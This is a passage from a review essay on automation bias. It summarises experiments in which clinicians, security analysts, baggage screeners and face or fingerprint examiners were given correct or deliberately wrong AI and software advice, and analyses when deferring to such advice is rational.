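Two lines of research have since complicated the theory. The first concerns feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found the usual effect only when participants learned after each image whether they had been right. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the same pattern among experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells. They also cite experiments in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them say "yes" too often. A fraud analyst who hears about the frauds they approved, but never about the honest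 customers they refused, gets similarly lopsided feedback. The theory would then predict too many rejections, even though fraud is rare.

Mind wandering may also help explain why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses for rare targets in most of their analyses. They randomly assigned people to rare or common targets but could not control whether their minds wandered, so another factor, such as tiredness, may have caused both the wandering and the misses. They also gave no feedback, so the study doesn't show how much mind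 wandering matters when people learn the outcomes.

If Dewis and colleagues are right, reviewers should miss more cases during long, dull stretches and fewer after a break. A reviewer whose threshold has shifted would instead keep missing the same borderline cases after the break.

### Anchoring and the search for confirmation

Anchoring is the tendency to keep later estimates too close to the first number seen. An analyst who sees a score of 600 before reading the order may start from "probably fraud" and adjust too little while reading. A rational analyst would also move their estimate towards an informative score, so a shift alone is not evidence of anchoring. The test is whether people still move their estimates towards a number they know is worthless.

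*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* comes close to this test. Students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator that was uninformative in some conditions. They partly adjusted to the indicator's quality but kept responding to useless warnings throughout the experiment. They had the most trouble ignoring these warnings when the indicator was part of the display they were judging. Anchoring would explain this, but the students may also have needed more time to learn that the warnings were useless.

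An output can also affect what the reviewer looks for. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes confirmation bias in clinicians, who give too much weight to evidence for the diagnosis they already have in mind and ignore evidence against it. A flag similarly puts a conclusion in the reviewer's mind at the start. Most honest orders have something odd about them if one looks for it, so a fraud analyst who expects fraud might notice an unfamiliar device and a new address, and stop before opening five years of ordinary purchases on the same account.

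Language models may strengthen reviewers' tendency to rely on automated outputs. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people put less effort into thinking of an alternative when they are given a fluent, coherent recommendation. A security analyst who opens a finished case file from an AI agent is in that position.

Logs of reviewers' work could help distinguish selective search from inattention. An inattentive reviewer opens few records, while a reviewer looking for confirmation may open many and take a long time, but will choose the ones most likely to support the output. If the same case were shown with the opposite output, the reviewer looking for confirmation should open different records.

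### Incentives

A reviewer can understand the evidence perfectly and still follow the software because they face worse consequences for disagreeing. Meyer and Kuchar's formula assumes that the reviewer and the organisation have the same stakes, but at work these may differ. Suppose a merchant loses as much from refusing an honest customer as from approving a fraud. The merchant should then refuse a payment only when fraud is more likely than not. But if managers blame the analyst nine times as much for an approved fraud as for a refused customer, the analyst does best to refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. Every flagged payment in the earlier example has a 15.4% chance, so the analyst will reject all 585 without reading further, and 495 honest customers will lose their purchases.

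Analysts who fear blame for missing fraud will reject more payments, whatever the score. If they instead fear blame for overruling the system, they will reject high-scoring payments and approve low-scoring ones, even when the details of the payment suggest the opposite.

Quotas can also lead reviewers to dismiss cases that the software did not mark. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a screening programme that recalls too many women can no longer cope with the real cases. Suppose a clinic can recall 40 women per 1,000, and its readers already recall that many. If software persuades them to recall 10 more, they have to drop 10 others, probably borderline cases that it did not mark. Some of those women may have cancers that the readers would have caught without the software. Raising the threshold for unmarked cases is a reasonable response to the limit, and the readers may not realise that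 they are doing it.

Paperwork can make disagreeing with the software slightly more work than agreeing. If an analyst has five minutes for an alert and must write a three-minute explanation only when overriding the software, agreeing is easier in doubtful cases. Requiring the same explanation for agreement should then raise the override rate, even though the analysts have no new evidence. If analysts agreed only out of inattention or trust, equal paperwork would change little, unless writing the explanation made them examine the alert more closely.

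### Loss of skill

Reviewers who let software judge for them get less practice at judging. Alberdi and colleagues cite Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) as an early warning that automation can affect human performance in unexpected ways. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes the danger of a system handing control back to a person whose skills have weakened and who is not ready to take over.

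Meyer and Kuchar's model gives an idea of what the organisation would lose. They estimate the best ability that a reviewer and an alerting system can reach together as:

d′ together ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3·d′H·d′A)

Here d′H is the reviewer's ability and d′A is the system's. If both are 2, their combined ability can reach about 2.6. If the reviewer's ability falls to 1, the combined ability can reach about 2.1, hardly better than the system alone. It then makes sense for the reviewer to defer more often, which gives them even less practice.

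Skill loss should be visible when the software is switched off. A reviewer who was anchoring on the score, or was afraid to overrule it, should recover almost at once. One who had stopped searching might need a few cases to resume the habit. A reviewer who has lost the skill will keep making mistakes, and one who trained with the software may never have learned the skill. Experiments that last an afternoon cannot test whether reviewers lose skill, because the decline would take months or years.

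### Algorithm aversion

The rival account is that reviewers rely on software too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people became averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) places both faults on one scale, on which a person checking an AI's work can be too lenient for the stakes (over-reliance) or too strict ("reflexive suspicion").

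An override rate alone does not establish automation bias (if low) or aversion (if high), because it may reflect how accurate the software is. More specific observations would help distinguish bias or aversion from a justified response to the software.

| Situation | Rational deference | Automation bias | Algorithm aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence on screen that the output is wrong | Overrides | Follows, or does not look | Overrides |
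| No evidence against an output from software more accurate than the reviewer | Follows | Follows | Often overrides |
| One visible mistake by software with a long good record | Changes little | Changes little | Overrides much more often |
| Reviewer learns that the software has become much less reliable | Follows less | Follows nearly as often | Already overrides often |
| Same advice, said to come from an equally accurate colleague | No change | Follows less, if the cause is trust in machines | Follows more |

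Reviewers may underuse the software's advice for reasons other than aversion to algorithms. People also adjust too little to base rates and costs, where no algorithm is involved. Comparing how reviewers treat advice from the software and from a colleague helps test this. If they give both equally little weight, they are slow to use any second opinion, and aversion to algorithms doesn't explain the underuse.

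The same person can trust the software's alerts too little and also assume too readily that no alert means no problem. An analyst may dismiss a real alert because the last fifty were false, and then skip a log search because there was no alert. Their average level of trust in the software might look about right despite both errors.

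## Experiments with clinicians

Hospitals can't give false results to doctors who are treating patients, but researchers can attach wrong advice to old scans whose outcomes they already know. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that guides the next step in care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

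Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion, but for only 19.8% of those with a wrong one. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better, at 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, scored 82.3% and 45.5%. If the 12 wrong suggestions are treated as seeded errors, an inexperienced radiologist caught two or three of them on average, and a very experienced one caught five or six.

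Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, although no AI was involved. Simulating the AI let the researchers choose which suggestions would be wrong, but a real system's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

The radiologists also never rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from the 12 mammograms being harder than the rest. Those 12 would have to be far harder, though, to explain a gap of 37 to 60 percentage points. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories may differ only in how soon the woman should come back.

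### Wrong silence and wrong flags

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with the tool, Lunit, which scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more. Lunit had found the cancer in 26 of the 40 women who had it and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 who did not.

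On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers found to five or six. Readers did better with the AI on the healthy women whom it wrongly flagged. Their median specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%, or from three women to five or six.

Marks on healthy tissue may help readers because of the scores attached to them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers, working alone, marked something suspicious. When the AI put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two readers still marked anything. A reader may well find a score of 10 out of 100 reassuring.

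Alternatively, the readers may just have recalled fewer women in the second round, whether sick or healthy, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. All of them read without AI first, and no comparison group read twice without it, so the AI's effect can't be separated from the effect of anything else that changed in those six weeks.

Even if the AI caused the whole drop in sensitivity, the readers may have been responding sensibly to what they knew. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, an ideal reviewer also misses a much larger share of the harmful cases for which the system gives no alert. In ordinary screening, a woman is almost always healthy if the AI finds nothing on her mammogram. But in this test set, 14 of the 20 cases that counted as negative results for the AI had cancer, and the readers could not have known this.

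The eye-tracking data don't establish how the readers missed the cancers. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 when working alone. On the AI's wrong flags, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. News reports misstate these durations. AuntMinnie attributes them to the missed cancers, and *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) gives them as 54 and 56 seconds.

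Taib and colleagues, whom Hall quotes, interpret the lower fixation rate as "reduced search effort". But 0.03 fewer fixations per second is only about one fewer every half a minute, which hardly seems enough to explain missing four or five cancers out of ten. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, which Jovchevski and colleagues would call strong automation bias.

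A similar change in where people look can be useful when the AI is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. With the AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) but spent longer looking at the lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4).

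The radiologists' accuracy also improved. Gommers and colleagues measured it as the area under the curve, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. It rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either change could be due to chance. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. That reassurance would be harmful if the AI gave a cancer a low score.

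In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) focused on wrong flags. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI and once without. Each session mixed aided and unaided scans, so reading order is less likely to explain the results than in the mammography study. The AI had flagged at least one harmless spot on 10 of the scans.

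Three of the radiologists had a year or less of experience in reading brain scans. They rated the harmless spots as certainly not aneurysms in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly flagged the spots. With the wrong flags, they also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots, up from 9. The three most experienced radiologists rated the spots as certainly harmless in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the AI. Yet the AI also helped the beginners most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

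Experience may therefore protect better against false alarms than against missed findings. An expert can recognise a harmless loop in a marked artery, but a cancer the software has not marked could be anywhere in the breast. The comments Kim and colleagues collected fit this explanation. Many of their readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss.

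The evidence for this contrast is thin because it compares three experts on one task with ten on another. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes earlier research in which both misses and false alarms increased when a detection aid failed. A wrong flag can also be hard to ignore even when a clinician doubts it. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up such a flag because of the possible legal consequences.

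### Correct judgements overturned

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted how often clinicians gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimates on screen. The AI was a real model that made substantial errors on about half of the images. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of that threshold as the true percentage.

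In 560 assessments with the AI, the participants changed their judgement to agree with it 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. That rate is within the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier research in other medical fields.

The AI nevertheless improved the estimates on average. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But an estimate can move closer to the true value and still cross to the wrong side of the cutoff for sequencing. Suppose the true share is 30%, and a pathologist first estimates 50%, then lowers this to 24% after seeing the AI's estimate of 20%. The error has fallen from 20 points to 6, but the pathologist would now wrongly reject the sample.

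Participants worked on half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The number of overturned judgements was the same with and without it (19 each), but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. Participants also moved closer to the AI's number under time pressure, with their average on a measure much like weight of advice rising from 0.48 to 0.54.

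Some of the 67 changes may not have been caused by the AI. People who estimate a percentage by eye often give a different answer two weeks later, and the study had no group repeat the task without the AI to measure how often that happens.

In the four experiments that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces or endoscopy videos. They gave their own answer to each case immediately before seeing advice that was right 70% to 80% of the time. One measure compares the odds of giving up a correct answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it, so a value of 1 means that both were equally common. The value was highest for heart traces, at 0.30, and was 0.02 for MRI scans. In all four experiments, clinicians therefore resisted wrong advice considerably more often than they gave in to it.

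The radiologists reading MRI scans also resisted correct advice. For every wrong answer they let the AI correct, they kept about seven. Campagner and colleagues treat this as a bias and recommend telling these radiologists more about what the technology can do. But the radiologists alone were right 79% of the time, and the AI 80%. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be right in only about 52% of their disagreements, so keeping their own answers would make the radiologists only slightly less accurate on average than adopting the AI's.

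To benefit from such an AI, a radiologist has to know when to accept its answer over their own. Radiologists with low confidence in their own answers relied on the AI more appropriately than the others did, but only when its advice came without an explanation. Campagner and colleagues calculate that even in the MRI experiment, the AI prevented one error for every 19 scans. For heart traces, which clinicians alone read correctly only 56% of the time, it prevented one error for every five.

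### Advice from language models

A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot. A language model may instead propose a diagnosis in fluent prose, and Sánchez argues that checking such a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one independently.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial published as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions as they liked. For one group, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions. The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead physicians even after training, but it can't show whether the training helped,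 because no untrained physicians took part.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 physicians with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Both groups saw the errors but only one saw warnings about accuracy, so the trial measured the effect of the warnings, not of the errors.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists. The gains were much smaller when the models' answers were biased.

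Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a median score of 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians did not do better, but they may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

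In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the model compare its analysis with the clinician's and criticise both, and got a larger benefit on the same cases. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% if they saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 82% if they saw it afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12, although the researchers had planted no errors in the model's output.

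Everett and colleagues also found that a clinician's answer can influence the AI's. All three of a clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 3% of sampled cases when the AI had answered first, but in 48% when it had already received the clinician's answer. A clinician may take this agreement for confirmation, although the AI could be repeating the clinician's own ideas. To give an independent second opinion, the AI would have to analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer.

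Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Trust in machines may therefore not be the main reason that people follow wrong advice. If it isn't, a colleague's wrong second opinion would carry some of the same risk.

### Why the effects range from 7% to a collapse

Part of the range comes from what researchers count. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Taib and colleagues look only at the cancers that the AI missed. Their typical reader lost four or five cancers in a set of 60 cases, which is also about 7% or 8% of all cases. If the AI in Rosbach's pathology study had been on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of its 20 images, the 38 overturned judgements would have been 27%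 of the 140 assessments of those images.

The experiments also differed in how they presented the wrong output.

| Experiment | Cases with wrong output | When clinicians saw the output |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | While rating the mammogram |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | While reading, six weeks after an unaided reading |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 of 20 | Before the original scan |
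| Rosbach and colleagues | About half of 20 | While estimating, two weeks after an unaided estimate |
| Campagner and colleagues | 20% to 30% | Immediately after giving their own answer |

**Share of wrong advice.** Clinicians' overall accuracy falls as more of the advice is wrong, even if they treat each piece of advice the same way. Based on the figures from Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists would be right on 62% of mammograms if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, but on 78% if 3% were. Clinicians may also treat advice differently depending on how often it is wrong. A clinician who has just seen ten correct suggestions in a row has good reason to accept the next one. The pathologists saw many poor estimates, which may have made them more sceptical.

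**Experience.** The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. In those that examined expertise or self-confidence, people with more of either were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But experienced clinicians are still influenced. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that AI raised emergency specialists' performance by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of collapsed lung. To gain that much from correct advice, the specialists must have changed many of their answers because of it.

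An experiment's result can depend on the kind of error it tests. The aneurysm study tested only wrong flags and found that experts were not misled by them, but it did not test how experts would handle an aneurysm the AI missed. Flags also differ from one another. A mark with a score of 10 out of 100 gives a reader much less reason to recall a woman than a category that seems to be the AI's verdict.

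Clinicians may be harder to influence once they have given their own answer. This would help explain the MRI result, but timing can't be the whole explanation, because the AI considerably influenced the orthopaedists reading X-rays, who also answered first.

**Case mix.** Advice can do little to change a judgement when the answer is obvious. A pathologist looking at an image with 80% tumour cells is unlikely to put it below 25%, whatever the AI's estimate. By contrast, the mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged in the study by Taib and colleagues were hard for people too. The typical reader, working alone, wrongly suspected 11 of those 14 healthy women (79%), while the radiologists in Gommers's experiment wrongly suspected only 11% of healthy women. The readers were therefore making many of the same mistakes as the AI before they saw its marks.

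Differences between cases also make it hard to interpret studies that only compare right with wrong advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. The advice may have caused this gap, or the tool may have failed on the children who were hardest to diagnose.

### From test sets to daily practice

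Of the 60 mammograms that Taib and colleagues used, 40 showed cancer, and the 20 scans in the aneurysm study contained 12 aneurysms. Researchers fill test sets with disease and errors because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe a few mistakes. Wolfe's laboratory study established that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe considers a screening population in which about 0.4% of women have cancer. Readers there would expect far fewer cancers than in a test set, and might be even quicker to accept that an unmarked mammogram is normal.

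A test set also exaggerates how often wrong output occurs. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and an AI misses one cancer in ten, it misses six. At the rates that Taib and colleagues measured, a reader would find about four of those six working alone and about two with the AI. The AI would make up for this loss if it helped the reader find two more of the other 54 cancers. Using the AI could therefore have a net benefit even if readers find far fewer of the cancers it misses. To find out whether it does, a screening programme would need to measure both effects on its own cases, where either rate may differ.

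Habit could make clinicians rely on AI more than these experiments suggest. The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had little experience with AI. Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that people used to a system performing well may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. A session of 60 cases is too short for readers to form such a habit, and errors in nearly half the output would tend to discourage it.

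Daily practice also has safeguards and pressures that the experiments left out. In a programme with two readers, the second radiologist may find a cancer that the first one missed, though this is less likely if both see the same AI output. In an experiment, a radiologist can dismiss a flag without having to defend the decision. At work, one radiologist in the aneurysm study remarked, referring doctors become uneasy when they hear that the AI found something, and the radiologist then has to justify disagreeing with it.

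## Experiments with security and fraud reviewers

The experiments with clinicians gave weak evidence that experienced reviewers resist a false alarm better than a false all-clear. A trial with professional security analysts tested the same people on both kinds of error.

### Phishing emails

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (fraudulent messages that impersonate a trusted sender). Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. One group of 56 analysts saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

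The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent called harmless and one harmless email that it called malicious. Bono told analysts in the first group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

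| Agent's verdict | Analysts' errors with the agent | Analysts' errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that analysts missed. A wrong "malicious" verdict made a small difference of six points, which could be due to chance. This fits the theory that a wrong all-clear misleads reviewers more than a false alarm does. The analysts who saw verdicts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, so they seem to have treated a flag as a reason to investigate.

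Trusting the agent when it cleared an email was still sensible. Bono paid analysts partly by score, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. On the 19 harmless emails that the agent had cleared, analysts who saw its verdicts scored about four points more than the control group. They lost only about 1.2 points on average on the planted malicious email that it had also cleared.

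The analysts deferred to the agent's "malicious" verdicts less than was rational. With these payments and error rates, Meyer and Kuchar's formula gives a threshold of 1 without the agent, 4.75 after a "not malicious" verdict and about 0.06 after a "malicious" one. An ideal analyst would therefore have confirmed nearly every "malicious" verdict, including the wrong ones. The real analysts rejected almost half of the wrong ones and 12% of the correct ones.

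The order of the emails may account for part of the result. Analysts with the agent saw the five emails it labeled "malicious" first and then 20 it labeled "not malicious", while the control group saw the emails in random order. After a long run of harmless emails, an analyst may expect the next one to be harmless regardless of the agent's verdict. A third group of 59 analysts saw the emails in the agent's order without any verdicts. Their results could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but the comparison of error rates above includes only the agent's users and the control group.

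Bono concludes that the agent should close emails without human review when it judges them harmless, as the product already does, because analysts mostly agree with it. But the analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. If the agent misses one malicious email in five, as it did in the experiment, analysts who review everything would catch about 81% of malicious emails, and analysts who review only the flagged ones would catch about 70%. To gain those 11 percentage points, they would have to read another 20 of every 25 emails. If the agent misses almost nothing, as in Bono's original collection, the extra reading is mostly wasted.

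Some AI filters miss far more than that. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that sorted computer-security alerts with no human reviewer. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had seen evidence of an attack. If analysts checked the closed alerts and did no better than Bono's analysts, they would reopen about half of those 21 to 31.

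### Airport baggage

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of bags, and at some airports software draws a red frame around possible explosives. When too many of these alarms are false, screeners ignore some of the correct ones. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a test of 122 professional screeners on simulated bags. In the worst condition, the software raised an alarm on 20% of harmless bags, and only 30% of its alarms were correct. Screeners then ignored about half of the correct alarms on hard-to-see targets.

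This is the loss of compliance that Meyer's theory predicts when false alarms are common. It is harder to defend as a rational response, because a 30% chance of a bomb easily justifies opening a bag, even if the screener sees nothing suspicious in the image. At a real checkpoint the share of correct alarms must be much lower, because hardly any passengers carry bombs.

A false alarm can also make a screener miss something else. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 112 professional screeners used a simulated explosives detector that found 75% of bombs and raised a false alarm on 7% of the other bags. The screeners also had to find guns and knives, which the detector was not designed to detect. For some screeners, the false alarms occurred on bags that contained a gun or knife, and the detector drew a red frame around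 something else in the bag. These screeners missed more knives than those whose detector never did this.

These screeners knew that a frame might be wrong and that a weapon might be elsewhere in the bag. After a false alarm, they may have checked the framed area, found nothing, and treated the whole bag as cleared. A security analyst could make the same mistake by investigating one flagged file, finding it harmless, and never looking at the rest of the computer.

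Letting screeners dismiss alarms can also reduce the number of explosives found. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* compared screeners working without software, screeners deciding whether each alarm was correct, and a rule that sent every bag with an alarm to further inspection. The automatic rule gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. Further inspection means opening the bag or testing it for traces of explosive, so it adds evidence that neither the software nor the screener had. A screener who dismisses an alarm after looking at the X-ray again prevents that inspection.

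### Faces

In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 members of the US public judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same stranger. Half of the 78 pairs did. After each judgement, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have reached 92.3% by always accepting the system's verdict.

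People were poor at telling when to accept the system's answer. According to Hua and colleagues' figures, participants who were wrong when the system was right switched to its answer only about half the time. On the pairs the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level, depending on how long they had seen the photographs. They therefore gave in to bad advice nearly as readily as to good advice. The estimate for bad advice is rough, because the system made only six errors. The photographs had also disappeared by the time the system's answer came, so participants could not look again.

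Participants' confidence in their own answer had a much clearer effect. When the system was right, they switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs where they had guessed and on 7% of those where they had felt sure. The rates were almost the same when the system was wrong. This fits Alberdi and colleagues' suggestion that people rely on a tool when they are unsure and have nothing better. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that an algorithm influenced people more when surgical masks made the faces harder to compare.

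People do not seem to need to believe that computers are better judges to be influenced by a computer's decision. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces looked. Some first saw an earlier decision about the pair, which the researchers attributed to either a person or a computer. The earlier decision influenced the ratings equally in both cases, much as incorrect advice did in the experiment with physicians that Sánchez cites.

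People also overrule software that never makes a mistake. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) told 110 Londoners that a face recognition system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The system was right on all 160 pairs in the experiment, yet no participant matched its score. In the half of the sample who answered questions about their trust in AI, trust was unrelated to how much they used the system's advice, so the reason may not be algorithm aversion. Participants may have trusted their own judgment of the faces, and might have overruled an equally accurate colleague just as often.

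Only 10% of the pairs showed different people. The participants judged each pair before seeing the system's answer. Half of them then saw the system's similarity score, while the others saw only "match" or "mismatch". Those who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "match", even in their initial judgements. Outputs on earlier cases may therefore still influence a reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the current output.

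Mueller and colleagues also had 111 people judge the same pairs without mentioning any system. These people leaned towards "match" about as much as those who had seen bare verdicts, so the rarity of mismatches, rather than the verdicts, could have produced the lean in both groups. If so, the similarity scores may have countered it by showing that some of the system's "match" verdicts were close calls.

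### Searching a database of suspects

Police also use face recognition to search for an unknown person among thousands or millions of photographs. The software returns a list of candidates, and an examiner decides whether any of them is the right person. Mistakes at this stage have contributed to wrongful arrests.

In Stewart and Kukucka (2025), *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 members of the public compared a suspect's face with those of three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the similarity of the highest-scored candidate to the suspect at 4.2, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. The faces gave them no good reason to see this difference, although the researchers had told them that the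 scores measured similarity.

The scores nevertheless had no measurable effect on whom participants identified. Each candidate received about a third of the identifications. An output can thus influence a reviewer's impression without changing the decision. The greater danger in this experiment was that 74% of participants identified somebody, even though "none of them" was an option.

In another task, the candidates came with random biographical details instead of scores. Of the participants who identified someone, 51% chose the man with a record of similar crimes, 26% chose the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the crime, and 23% chose the man who had served in the military. These results show why hiding the software's score would not be enough to make a review independent if the screen still displayed a criminal record. They don't establish that a criminal record sways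 people more than a score does, because the candidates were Black men in this task and white men in the other.

Fingerprint examiners work from similar lists. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) inserted test cases into the ordinary work of 23 professional examiners, who did not know they were in an experiment. Each examiner compared 160 marks, like those found at crime scenes, with lists of 10 or 20 candidate prints. Most lists contained no match. In the others, the researchers put the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

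The examiners failed to identify 27% of the true matches. The miss rate was 26% at both the top and the bottom of the list, and position made no statistically significant difference overall. In fast comparisons, however, examiners were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top. They chose their own pace, so the experiment doesn't prove that haste caused the misses. Examiners also spent longer on the top candidate, which is sensible if the software usually ranks well but harmful when a match is further down.

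The examiners made only 49 wrong identifications in 55,200 comparisons, or 12 after the researchers excluded probable clerical errors. Most involved candidates near the top of the list. Dror and Wertheim argue that the ranking biased the examiners, particularly where they chose a wrong print above the true match. But the researchers describe moving only the true match. If the other prints stayed in the software's order, those near the top would also have looked most like the mark, and an examiner could have mistaken them for a match in any position. In other tests, changing the numerical scores beside the prints had no apparent effect.

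### Payment fraud

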